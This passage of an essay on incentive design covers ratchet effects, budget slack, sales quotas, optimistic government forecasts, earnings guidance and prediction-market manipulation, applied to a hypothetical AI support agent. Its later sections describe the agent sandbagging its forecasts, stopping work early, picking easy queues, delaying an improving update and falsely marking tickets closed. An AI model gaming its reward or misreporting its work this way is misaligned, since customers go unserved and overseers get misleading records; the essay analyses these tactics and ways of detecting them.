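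The ratchet can return even under straight-line pay if the company resets the pay line after results improve. Suppose a manager finds a way to raise results by 10%, but has to work harder every year to sustain it. If the company uses this year's results as the starting point for next year's bonus, the manager is rewarded for only the first year of that extra work. Jensen recommends fixing the pay lines several years ahead, using long-term growth estimates, but admits there is no perfect way to adjust them as markets change.

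### What straight-line pay leaves unsolved

Weitzman considered abolishing targets and paying a fixed rate for results, and thought this might work where nobody needed to coordinate. In a planned economy, however, other enterprises have to know roughly how much of each part or material they will receive. A shortage can be disastrous, and an unexpected surplus may be almost worthless. Jensen could reply that the company can still ask for forecasts and plan with them, but Freixas and colleagues note that under straight-line pay, the firm does just as well announcing several other numbers as it does announcing the true one.

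An agent may even lose money by forecasting accurately. Suppose it earns $10 for each ticket it closes, and checking the queue carefully on Monday takes as long as closing one ticket. A careful forecast then costs it $10 in lost earnings, so it would do better to guess, even if it had no wish to deceive anyone.

A straight line is also appropriate only if each extra unit is worth the same to the principal. Suppose the head of support has sent the human staff home because the agent forecast 80 tickets. Each ticket short of 80 then leaves a customer waiting overnight, while each ticket beyond 80 only clears the queue early. Both Weitzman and Freixas et al. recognise that a shortage can do more harm than an equal surplus does good, which is a reason to penalise shortfalls more heavily than surpluses are rewarded. The Soviet reform that Weitzman analysed did this with a bonus that depended on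 both the target an enterprise chose and how well it met that target.

Some managers would object that targets make people work harder. Jensen cites a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke, who counted more than 500 studies of goal-setting, about 90% of which had positive results. Locke also reported an average improvement of 16% from one survey of real organisations. Jensen replies that such studies rarely measure the harm from distorted plans and manipulated results. He guesses that this harm usually outweighs the benefit, but concedes that good statistical evidence is lacking. Until someone measures both, a company can't assume that people will work as hard without targets.

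Changing the pay formula may not stop the manipulation either. In a laboratory study by Schweitzer and colleagues, people who had nearly met a goal lied about their performance 48% of the time when meeting it earned them money, and 35% of the time when it didn't. People who were only asked to do their best lied 15% of the time. The study tested false reports of results, not deliberately low forecasts, but people who care about meeting a goal for its own sake also have a reason to ask for an easier one.

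Reputation can create the same motive. If a customer judges the ticket agent by how often it falls short of its forecasts, an agent that honestly forecasts 80 will fall short in nearly half of all weeks, while one that forecasts 65 will do so in only 12%. The sandbagging agent will look more reliable, although its forecasts are less informative. Success can also bring unwelcome work. Freixas and colleagues mention an efficient typist who is soon given more to type than anyone else and may regret having shown how fast she is.

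Forecasts also affect which resources an agent receives. If a forecast of 60 brings in more people to help with the queue, an agent that benefits from the help has a reason to forecast low. An agent that wants a second queue has a reason to exaggerate if a high forecast would get it one. Jensen's proposal would stop the head of support from using the forecast to set pay or decide promotions. But the head of support asked for the forecast to decide how many staff to bring in, so an agent that cares about that decision can still gain from a false forecast.

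## What budgets and official forecasts show

Jensen's evidence against paying managers by their own forecasts consists mostly of cases. Besides the beverage company that ran out of stock, he describes a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses. They then had the machines finished in a warehouse near the customer. The managers earned their bonuses, but the extra expense lowered the company's profit.

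Another company compared five years of budgets with results and found that the only figure it had ever hit was net income, on which bonuses depended. Revenues and expenses were off budget by at least 10%. Revenues usually fell short, and managers cut spending, mostly on research and investment, to reach the profit target. For example, if a company budgets $100 million of revenue and $90 million of expenses, and revenue comes in 10% short, managers have to cut $10 million of spending to keep the $10 million profit. Hitting the profit target this way every year isn't evidence that managers can predict profits.

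The same company worked on its budget from May to November each year. Senior managers worked backwards from the profit that stock-market analysts expected, while the heads of divisions offered forecasts that they could probably meet without infuriating the chief executive. They bargained over the gap, and the better negotiator took on less of it. For five years one division cited the cost of making a product more secure as a reason for a lower target. Head office refused each time, and the division never started the work. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the work would have prevented.

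Jensen admits that the evidence on the costs of such systems is "not extensive", but believes that fixing them could raise productivity by 50–100% in some places. That figure relies on Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded what he and his co-workers produced. Roy estimated that output would rise by between 33% and 150% if the machinists stopped holding back. He studied only one shop, and Jensen picked the company cases to illustrate an argument, so this evidence doesn't show how common the problem is or what it usually costs. Studies of whole sales forces have found smaller gains.

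### Sales forces whose pay changed

Sales forces offer better evidence because companies count sales anyway and change their pay plans on a known date. The marketing professors Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modelled how 87 salespeople at an American contact-lens maker responded to quotas over three years. Their model predicted that the company would earn more without quotas because salespeople would no longer gain by postponing sales or effort, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Rigoglioso 2011). The company dropped the quotas at the start of 2009, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month.

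This is close to a trial of Jensen's proposal, and the researchers made their prediction before they saw the result. But the 9% figure comes from comparing the company's revenue before and after the change, so it may include the effects of other events in 2009. Nair doesn't claim that every company should drop its quotas, and suggests that managers first look at how their own sales moved when quotas or incentives changed in the past.

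Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a pharmaceutical company in an emerging market to make a narrower change. Salespeople in 458 territories had earned a lump sum for reaching a quarterly quota. The new plan instead paid them a commission on every sale above a lower quota, set so that a team that exactly reached its old quota would earn the same under either plan. For the ticket agent, this would be like replacing a $410 bonus at 80 tickets with $20.50 for each ticket above 60. In a week when the agent could close only 75, it would have no reason to go past 60 under the old plan, but under the new one it would be paid for the 15 tickets above 60.

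Sales productivity rose by about 24%, with the largest gains among the weakest performers. Under both plans, salespeople pushed sales into the next period when they were unlikely to reach their quota and pulled sales forward when they were close to it, but they did so more under the lump-sum plan. The new plan kept quotas, and a salesperson would still have earned more with a lower one. The results support a steady commission over a single jump in pay, but they don't show what would happen to forecasts if pay no longer depended on a target.

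The commission plan also had a drawback. The company wanted its salespeople to visit doctors, but didn't pay directly for these visits because it couldn't trace a pharmacy sale back to a particular doctor's prescription. Once salespeople had met their quota, those on the lump-sum plan put more effort into such unpaid tasks than those on commission, who could still earn more by selling. An AI agent rewarded for every ticket it closes would likewise have no reason to stop and report the software fault that keeps producing the same complaint.

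*Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, a structural analysis of bonus plans, found that quarterly lump-sum bonuses improved the results of weak performers by keeping them on track for their annual quotas. This seems to conflict with the study by Kishore and colleagues, in which weak performers made large gains after losing a lump-sum bonus, but the two companies may have had different problems. A quarterly bonus can break a distant annual goal into nearer ones, but it does little for someone who already expects to miss the quarterly goal.

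### Do people hold back to keep targets low?

The manager surveys in *The Ratchet Effect* found that companies tend to raise targets after good results. *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting* (Leone and Rock, 2002) found that budgets rose more after a good year than they fell after a bad one. This gives managers more reason to hold back, because one lucky year can raise their target and later bad years won't fully reverse the increase.

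It is harder to establish that people hold back in response to ratcheting, where beating one goal leads to a higher one. In *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, Brahm and Poblete (2018) tested this with 53 salespeople at CCU, a Chilean drinks company whose sales later rose when it reduced ratcheting. They raised the monthly goal for one category of drinks and lowered it for another. CCU pays according to the ratio of sales to goal, so a lower goal makes each sale in that category worth more. Salespeople who didn't expect their supervisors to ratchet sold more of the category with the lower goal. Those who expected heavy ratcheting sold less of it, which is consistent with a fear that beating an easy goal would get them a harder one.

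CCU's union leaders described the same problem in a 2017 document, which called the company's goal-setting a "brake on sales" and quoted a salesperson who just met the goals. Bojilov and colleagues also found that going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales twice as much as going from an average amount to a high one. A company that reduces heavy ratcheting without ending it may therefore gain less than it hopes.

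Two other studies in their review found similar results. The economists Bellemare and Shearer told tree planters that their pay per tree would rise if early productivity was low, or fall if early earnings were too high, and the planters cut their effort by about 20%. Macartney studied schools that earned a bonus when pupils improved on earlier scores by a set amount. Pupils' results dropped under the scheme, possibly because teachers were avoiding high scores that later classes would have to beat. But nobody could observe what individual teachers did, so this evidence is weaker than the sales records.

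Two large randomised trials found that workers barely slowed down when working fast would raise the speed their company expected later. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports both trials. In the first, a warehouse company randomly assigned 1,294 new workers to a bonus with this feature or one without it. Workers whose bonus had the feature were only 0.1% slower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model of fully rational workers had predicted a slowdown of at least 5.5%. The second trial ran for ten months with 1,447 workers and found a slowdown of 1.0%.

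These workers did care about money, since they worked 12.5% harder when the company first added a bonus with fixed target speeds to their hourly wage. But they seem to have overlooked how their speed would affect later targets. When warehouse workers tried a similar scheme online, only 19% mentioned this effect in describing the best way to work. With a simpler version, 44% mentioned it, and workers held back more. People who did well on a test of noticing the less obvious parts of a problem also responded more strongly.

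This helps explain why the results from the warehouse and CCU differ. CCU's salespeople had years to learn how their goals changed, and their response didn't vary with education. They also had few comparable employers to move to. Holding back may therefore be common among people who understand the ratchet and can't easily leave, and rare among new workers on a complicated bonus plan.

### Goals that managers help to set

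In the sales-force studies, the company set the targets. *An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal* (Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole, 2010) covers a case closer to the ticket agent's. A US retailer introduced a bonus for performance against sales goals that its store managers helped to set. Over ten quarters at 61 stores, the goals fell and became better predictors of sales.

Part of the improvement in accuracy was real, because the new goals took in information that the old ones had missed. The rest came from managers "meeting but not beating" their goals. Anyone who looked only at the gap between goals and sales would have credited the managers with better forecasting, when some of them had just become better at stopping once they reached their goals. Goals differed systematically from one manager to another, but not from one supervisor to another, so the managers' own behaviour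 seems to have mattered more than how strict their supervisors were.

Spending budgets can produce the opposite behaviour. A manager who asks for $1 million is also forecasting what the work will cost, and leftover money suggests that the forecast was too high. *On a Spending Spree* (Décaire and Sosyura) found that managers with money left over increased their investment sharply just before the budget deadline. Compared with other investments, these late ones led to lower sales and weaker margins, and more of them were worth less than they cost. Managers who had used up their budgets early stopped spending until the next one began. In both cases, spending depended partly on the budget calendar, not only on which projects were worth doing.

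### How much people lie in experiments

In a company, nobody can be sure what a manager privately expected. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying the private information themselves. In a typical budgeting experiment, a participant learns what a project will cost and asks a superior for money to carry it out. The participant keeps whatever the project doesn't need, and the superior can't check the cost. A purely selfish participant would ask for as much as the rules allow.

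Most people ask for less than the maximum they could get. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) found that participants often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, and generally didn't lie more when lying paid more. They were less honest under a contract that gave them a smaller share of the surplus. In a more recent budgeting experiment with 110 participants, misreporting averaged about 38% of the maximum, with averages from 27% to 52% across three ways of handling their budget proposals.

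Managers also affect how honestly employees report their budgets. Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill, in *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting*, found that employees reported more honestly when managers had the power to reject their budgets, whether or not they worked remotely. Kuang, Majerczyk and Yang (2023), in *The Behavioral Effects of Social Distance and Residual Claim Distribution*, found that the effect of feeling closer to a manager on employees' honesty depended on how much of the remaining money went to the manager. People apparently consider who loses money from a lie as well as what they gain from it.

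Other experiments ask people to set targets for their own work. Young (1985) found that participants chose targets below what they could achieve, and that those who disliked risk left themselves more of this slack. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) found that a pay scheme designed to reward truthful targets reduced slack when only the participants knew their own ability. Accounting researchers now distinguish between slack that people build in to gain money and slack that protects them against bad luck. *Productivity versus Efficiency* (Andrassy, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pay scheme can remove the reason for the first kind while leaving the second in place.

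Their own experiment shows how easily the protective kind can change. They asked 171 business students to count letters in small grids and to choose one of ten targets before each round. Students earned a bonus only if they reached their target, and it rose in equal steps from $1.50 for the easiest target to $15 for the hardest. Some had two minutes to finish as many grids as they could, while others had to finish 12 grids as quickly as possible. The targets were equally hard in both groups, but students who had to finish 12 grids saw the bonus as riskier and chose targets 12% lower. Larger random errors in measuring performance lowered targets by about another 5%.

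The paper describes this pay as truth-inducing because a student who knows exactly what they can do earns most by choosing that target. The pay no longer induces truth when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the ticket agent earns $10 for each ticket in its forecast if it reaches the forecast, and nothing otherwise. If it knew on Monday that it would close exactly 80 tickets, it would forecast 80 and earn $800. If it knows only that the total will fall between 60 and 100, a forecast of 80 earns an average of about $410, while a forecast of 60 earns $600 every week. Forecasting 60 is therefore best even for an agent that cares only about its average pay, so a cautious target under such a scheme does not by itself show that someone fears risk.

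The experiment also doesn't clearly show whether the students built in much slack overall. Those with two minutes chose an average target of about 12 grids, but at the average practice-round pace they would have finished only 11. They may have expected to improve. The experiment is better evidence of what makes people lower their targets than of how far below their ability they normally set them.

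One experiment tested Jensen's proposal against its main alternatives, though it measured false reports of results rather than low forecasts. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon had 158 students make words from jumbled letters and report their own scores. Some earned 40 cents a word, some earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, and others competed for a bonus. Students with the nine-word target falsely claimed more than two and a half times as many words as those paid by the word, but produced about as many real words as the other students.

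Paying by the word did not end the cheating, because every false claim still earned money. The researchers ran each pay plan in just one session of 50 to 56 students, so differences between the sessions could have affected the comparison. Even so, the students' behaviour fits the earlier finding that people are more tempted to lie when they have narrowly missed a target. With the nine-word bonus, someone who had made eight words could gain $3.60 by adding one false word, compared with 40 cents under the piece rate.

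### When a high forecast brings in money

Companies' forecasts tend to be too low when they serve as targets, whereas governments' economic forecasts tend to be too high. A government that forecasts faster growth can also forecast higher tax revenue, and so announce more spending or lower taxes without appearing to borrow more. If taxes take 40% of national income, one extra percentage point of forecast growth raises the revenue ministers can plan with by about 0.4% of national income. Ministers benefit as soon as they publish the budget, while any shortfall comes later and may be left to their successors.

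*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated both growth and their budget balances. Their forecasts of the budget balance were too high by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger in booms, when a government that expects the boom to last sees no need to save.

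Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, yet Frankel found that their forecasts were even more biased than those of other countries. Frankel and Schreger (2013) later found that euro-area governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above the limit. They tended to forecast a rapid improvement that did not happen. Under such a rule, a government can issue an optimistic forecast instead of cutting spending, at least until the actual deficit is known.

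Officials may sincerely expect a boom to continue, as many other people do. But sincere optimism alone doesn't obviously explain why the bias grows when a government breaches a deficit limit. We would expect the bias to grow if what a government stood to gain affected its forecast. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a deficit above the limit may also reflect bad luck that officials honestly expect to pass.

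Large public projects show a similar bias. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners often underestimate a project's difficulties, but that this works out well because they also underestimate people's ability to solve them. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested this on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, where Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. They checked whether unexpectedly high construction costs came with even larger unexpected benefits, using first-year benefits as a guide. This was rare, and planners had more often underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits.

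Planners who compete for funding gain by making a project look good on paper, and some do so deliberately. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein add that others probably talk themselves into estimates that suit their hopes, and that even the planners themselves may not know which they are doing. Selection could add to the bias even when every estimate is honest. If ten teams make imperfect estimates and the government funds the project that looks best, it will tend to pick one whose estimate is too favourable.

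### Taking the forecast away from the government

Under budget institutions introduced from 2000, Chile has panels of outside experts, rather than the government, estimate the economy's underlying growth and the long-run price of copper, an important source of government revenue. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in booms. The country ran surpluses when copper prices were high in the mid-2000s and had money to spend in the recession that followed.

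Evidence from one country isn't conclusive, but comparisons across countries suggest the same thing. Frankel and Schreger found less forecast bias in euro countries that had adopted certain budget rules and institutions at home. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) studied the councils that many countries have set up to check or produce budget forecasts. Countries with these councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and kept to their budget rules more often.

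However, governments that already want honest budgets are more likely to create a council, so part of the difference may have existed beforehand. Many councils also date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when forecasters everywhere had new reasons to be cautious, so a before-and-after comparison could credit the council for caution that the crisis caused. The best evidence would come from governments that had to accept a council for reasons unrelated to their own honesty, but such cases are rare.

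Britain went further than most countries in 2010, when it moved the official forecast from the Treasury to a new Office for Budget Responsibility. Ministers still set policy, but they can no longer choose a growth forecast that makes their policies look affordable. An independent forecaster has less reason to shade its numbers, but it can still be wrong in the same direction for a long time. For years the Office expected a recovery in productivity growth that did not happen, and in November 2025 it cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year.

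Ministers can also influence the independent forecast through the policies they announce, because the Office has to base it on the government's stated plans. Year after year from 2011, British governments planned to raise fuel duty and then cancelled the increase. Meanwhile, the Office kept counting revenue from rises that few people expected.

Governments can also ignore or weaken the forecaster. In September 2022, the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. Government borrowing costs jumped, and ministers soon reversed most of the cuts. Investors had other reasons for alarm, so the episode doesn't show how much the missing forecast mattered. Parliament later passed a law to make it harder to skip the forecast. In Hungary, after the Fiscal Council criticised the government's budget plans in 2010, the government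 removed the council's staff funding and replaced it with a much weaker body.

### What carries over to software agents

The findings about the shape of the reward depend least on human psychology. If training rewards an agent for closing 60 tickets and adds nothing for the sixty-first, the reward doesn't encourage it to close more, just as CCU's pay plan gave its salespeople little reason to sell beyond the cap. But the agent may not stop at 60. People stop partly because work is tiring and they would rather do something else. A program may have no equivalent reason to stop unless training also penalizes it for using time or computing power, or rewards it for matching its forecast.

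The warehouse trials suggest that evidence from people may understate the ratchet effect in capable software. Most of the workers did not notice that working faster now would mean a harder target later, and the better reasoners responded more strongly. An agent that can read its own reward rules and work out the consequences might notice immediately. Training could also teach an agent to hold back without any such reasoning, if it rewarded the agent over many weeks and holding back happened to score well.

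Human honesty is a much less certain guide to how an AI agent will behave. Participants in the budgeting experiments gave up money because they disliked lying or cared about how their superior would see them. A software agent might be more or less honest than they were, depending on how its developer trained it. A support desk can't assume that its agent will leave three-fifths of the possible gain unclaimed. It also can't assume that letting a manager reject forecasts will make the agent more truthful, since that power may have worked on people through embarrassment or fear of rejection.

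Risk aversion may not carry over to AI agents either. Training that raises an agent's average score gives it no general reason to prefer a safe reward to a risky one with the same average. But a cautious forecast can still earn a higher average reward under the wrong formula, such as when the ticket agent earns $10 for every ticket it forecast, but only if it reaches that forecast.

Applying the evidence from governments to an AI agent takes even fewer assumptions about the agent, because someone else may be the one who gains from a skewed forecast. A company selling a support agent wants customers to believe that it will close a lot of tickets, and a manager who wants to buy it may need a high forecast to get the money approved. Either could publish an inflated number regardless of what the agent reported. The head of support would then have a forecast that is too high, rather than too low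 as when an agent forecasts 60 to protect its bonus, and adding 20 to every forecast would make the error larger.

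## Holding the outcome to the forecast

Rewarding the ticket agent for accuracy gives it a reason to stop closing tickets once it reaches its forecast, even if it never tires. A bonus for reaching the forecast only leaves it without a reason to continue. Suppose the head of support penalizes the agent by the square of the difference between its forecast and its weekly total. If the agent forecasts 60 tickets, it loses one point for closing 61 and 100 points for closing 70.

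An honest agent forecasts 80 and works as well as it can. Its total then falls anywhere from 60 to 100, and the squared gap between forecast and total averages 140. The agent can halve this penalty without changing its forecast by stopping at the eightieth ticket, because then it is penalized only in weeks when it completes fewer than 80. It can avoid the penalty entirely by forecasting 60 and stopping at the sixtieth ticket.

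| Forecast | What the agent does | Average penalty | Average tickets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Works at its best all week | 140 | 80 |
| 80 | Stops at 80 | 70 | 75 |
| 70 | Stops at 70 | 9 | 69 |
| 60 | Stops at 60 | 0 | 60 |

With the perfect record in the last row, the desk handles an average of 20 fewer tickets a week, and a head of support who checks forecasts against results will find nothing wrong. The agent doesn't have to plan this, since training it to keep the penalty low would favour low forecasts followed by early stops. The section on payment rules covers formulas that remove the incentive.

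*The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict what will happen. The player could make an accurate prediction by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. The ticket agent in the earlier example did the same when it gave itself a 0% chance of closing 90 tickets and then stopped at 89.

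A footballer who predicts a loss can make his forecast come true by losing on purpose, but he can't ensure a win. When failure is easier to arrange than success, rewarding accurate forecasts tends to make results worse.

### Steering, skill and promises

Steering means changing the outcome so that it fits the forecast. The footballer steers by acting. A forecaster can also steer by announcing a forecast that other people react to, which the next section covers. Shah and Steinhardt, in *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, similarly distinguish predictions that change behaviour by giving people information from prediction markets that give them an incentive to act.

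An agent is steering if a different forecast would have led it to produce a different result. A close match between forecast and outcome doesn't prove that, because a good forecaster with steady work will also get close. Suppose another agent handles only password resets, and closes 80 a week because 80 always arrive. If it had forecast 70, it would still have closed 80 and its forecast would have been wrong, whereas an agent that was steering would have stopped at 70.

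The head of support can't rerun a week with a different forecast, but can look for signs of steering in a series of results. An agent that stops closing tickets at 80 never exceeds a forecast of 80, whereas an honest agent with the same forecast has only about a 1 in 800 chance of going ten weeks without exceeding it. The head of support could also announce that accuracy won't count in some randomly chosen weeks and see whether the agent closes more tickets in those weeks.

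People who keep their promises also make the outcome match what they said earlier. But a promise to close 60 tickets normally means at least 60, and the head of support won't object to 75. The squared penalty penalizes 15 extra tickets as much as 15 too few.

### When a principal wants the outcome to match

Soviet planners had good reason to want results close to the forecast, because other factories were waiting for the parts. Weitzman shows that if the fine for each missing unit is larger than the cost of the extra effort needed to make it, the enterprise will always produce at least the announced target. This is steering too, but it raises output and lets planners rely more on the target.

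The ticket agent already works at its limit, so it can only steer the outcome downwards, by closing fewer tickets than it could. It might seem that the desk would sometimes accept fewer closed tickets in exchange for certainty about the number. Suppose 100 tickets arrive each week, and human staff handle whatever the agent doesn't close. Staff cost $5 a ticket if the desk books them in advance and $10 in overtime.

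- **If the agent always stops at 60**, the desk books staff for the other 40 tickets and pays $200.
- **If the agent works at its best and the desk plans for 80**, it pays $100 for staff to handle 20 tickets. It also needs overtime for an average of about five more, which brings the total to about $151.

Even if overtime were ruinously expensive, the agent wouldn't need to stop at 60 tickets for the desk to be sure of coping every week. An agent working at its best always closes at least 60, so the desk could book staff for 40 tickets at the same cost of $200.

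Holding results down helps the principal only when a surplus does harm. On an electricity grid, for example, supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so a power station that produces more than it scheduled can cause trouble. But even a grid operator wants the station to schedule what it can produce, rather than schedule too little and stick to it.

### Easy predictions and unwelcome improvements

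If the agent can choose its work, it can lower its penalty before it starts. Suppose it can swap its usual queue for one of simple requests, of which it would close exactly 70 every week. With the usual queue, an honest agent at its best closes an average of 80 tickets and has an average penalty of 140. With the simple queue, it can forecast 70 and have no penalty, so a reward for accuracy favours the simple queue even though the desk closes an average of ten fewer tickets a week.

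The agent faces a similar choice within a single queue. It could send every customer a standard reply, which takes a known amount of time, or look for a software fault, a search that might close 30 tickets at once or none. The search may close more tickets on average, but it makes the weekly total harder to predict.

An unexpected improvement can also raise the agent's penalty once it has made its forecast. Suppose the agent forecasts 80 on Monday morning, and that afternoon the developer offers an update that would let it close ten more tickets a week. If the agent installs the update and works at its best, it will close an average of 90 tickets. The forecast will then be ten too low on average, which adds ten squared, or 100, to the average penalty, raising it from 140 to 240. An agent that can't easily stop early therefore has a reason to put off the update until it can make a new forecast.

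The update would benefit an agent that can stop early, but it would do little for the desk. If the agent still stopped at 80, it would reach that number in more weeks, and its average penalty would fall from 70 to about 9. The desk would gain about four tickets a week instead of ten.

### Companies that forecast their own earnings

Many listed companies publish forecasts of their own earnings, known as guidance, and investors compare these with the results. Accounting researchers broadly agree that companies manage their reported earnings towards targets, partly through bookkeeping and partly by changing how they run the business. They disagree about how to interpret the statistical evidence.

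*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports survey responses from about 400 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviews with others. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Executives believed that investors see a company with volatile earnings as riskier, even if its cash flows are the same, and that smooth earnings are easier for analysts to predict. The ticket agent makes the same trade when it chooses the simple queue.

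The executives preferred to change real business decisions rather than adjust the accounts within the rules, possibly because recent frauds had made accounting adjustments look suspect. This may be worse for shareholders, because an accounting adjustment mostly moves profit from one period to another on paper, while a company that cancels a worthwhile project permanently loses the profit from it.

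Missing its own guidance can hurt a company because it suggests that the managers can't predict the company's future. Investors also assume that most companies can "find the money" to cover a gap of one or two cents a share, so they may take a small miss as a sign of hidden problems. This assumption makes it hard to give up steering results toward the forecast, because a company that reports an honest miss looks worse than it is. Some executives were reluctant to start publishing forecasts at all because they would then find it hard to stop.

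The survey also provides weak evidence that guidance turns forecasts into targets. Overall, 85% of executives said that earnings in the same quarter of the previous year were an important benchmark, compared with 74% for the analysts' consensus forecast. At companies that gave substantial guidance, executives rated the two about equally important. But analysts also follow those companies more closely, which could explain the result just as well.

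Only about 10% of the executives invited to take part did so, and people don't always do what they say they would. Still, executives have no obvious reason to boast about sacrificing value. A more serious limitation is that the 78% figure is about smooth earnings in general, so it doesn't show how many executives would give up value to hit a number they had forecast themselves.

The total cost may be large. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, concluded that companies striving to hit earnings targets had destroyed more value than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time, and had done so legally. A survey can't measure such a loss precisely, but it can reveal value that companies gave up and that their accounts don't show.

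### Traders who can influence the event

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when a project finishes on time sells for 60 cents, the price implies a roughly 60% chance of that happening. Some companies run such markets among their own staff, who may know whether a project is late because they work on it.

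*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models what happens when these traders can also affect the project. Those who bet on success gain by helping the project, and those who bet against it gain by obstructing it. The two sides waste some of their effort cancelling each other out, but usually not all of it.

In the paper's two-trader case, the one whose own estimate is closer to 50% pushes harder, because the same push has more effect on an uncertain event. A push that raises a 50% chance to 55% would raise a 10% chance to only about 12%. When the project looks likely to fail, the optimist is closer to 50%, so betting helps the project. When it looks likely to succeed, the pessimist is closer, so betting hinders it.

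Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, show that traders can also cooperate without agreeing to. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, will each rate a teacher 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and a market forecasts the average of their ratings. The price starts at 0.5. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both give their ratings. Each trader earns the amount by which their trade reduced the squared error of the price.

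1. If Alice raises the price, she earns more when the average is high, so she will rate the teacher 1 whatever she thinks of the teaching.
2. Bob can work this out from the price. If Alice has raised it to less than 0.75, he earns most by raising it to 1 and also rating the teacher 1.
3. If she has raised it above 0.75, he earns more by moving it back to 0.5 and rating the teacher 0, which makes her forecast wrong.
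4. Alice therefore stops at 0.75, the highest price at which Bob will still go along with her. She earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625.

The final price is exactly right, but the teacher learns almost nothing from it about what either student thought. If Bob is unlikely to trade, and rates honestly when he doesn't, Alice has to predict his real opinion, and her price becomes informative. But even a small chance that he will trade can prevent this. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), which uses an earlier version of the model, gives an example in which Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob likes the teacher. Under the quadratic score, she does best by setting up the collusive outcome if the chance that he will trade is more than about 5%.

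Real students behaved much better than Alice and Bob. *Instructor Rating Markets*, by Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, describes markets run in 2010 on the ratings of ten classes at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. More than 200 people took part, and students enrolled in a class could both trade on its rating and help decide it. Several classes had only three to five raters, so a single student could greatly change the rating.

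The researchers nevertheless found little manipulation. In seven classes, they could compare the ratings with the university's official evaluations, which didn't affect anyone's winnings, and the correlation was 0.86. In the clearest exception, three students controlled a fifth of one class's rating. They sold contracts on the class, all rated it low, and together made about 9,000 units of the virtual trading currency.

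The students were competing for raffle prizes worth at most $150. Some may not have noticed the opportunity, like the warehouse workers who overlooked the ratchet, and others may have cared more about giving honest feedback.

Distorting a prediction market's price is different from influencing the event itself. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in an experiment covering 817 markets and could still detect the effect on prices after 60 days, although other traders had partly reversed it. Traders can profit by correcting a false price. But if someone makes the event match the price, the price turns out to be right, and anyone who bet against it loses money.

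### Changing the event or changing the record

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet $84,000 on which words would be said during the call, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong said on the call that he had been following the market, DL News reported. He could settle the bets by speaking, whether or not he had money on them.

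Even when an event is hard to change, the record that settles a bet on it may be easy to change. In November 2025, someone edited an online map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. The betting site Polymarket used the map to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture an intersection there. Trading on that bet totaled more than $1.3 million, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*.

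The advance vanished from the map after the bet had resolved, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. Responsible Statecraft noted that the Institute for the Study of War, which publishes the map, did not mention gambling in its statement about the edit. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that whoever made the edit had a bet.

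Paris had a similar case in April 2026. On two evenings, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 4°C and 5°C, amid heavy betting on the day's highest temperature. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the national weather service, Météo-France, suspected tampering and referred the case to the police. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that the service also filed a formal complaint. If the suspicion is right, someone changed the reading without changing the weather. The airport also relies on these readings for safety, so tampering could endanger people uninvolved in the bets.

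A software agent that keeps its own records has a similar opportunity. The ticket agent can guarantee a low forecast by stopping early, but it can't guarantee a high one that way. If it can mark tickets as closed without solving them, it can forecast 100 every week and always appear to be right. The head of support would then see high forecasts and a perfect accuracy record, while customers were angry that their problems hadn't been solved.

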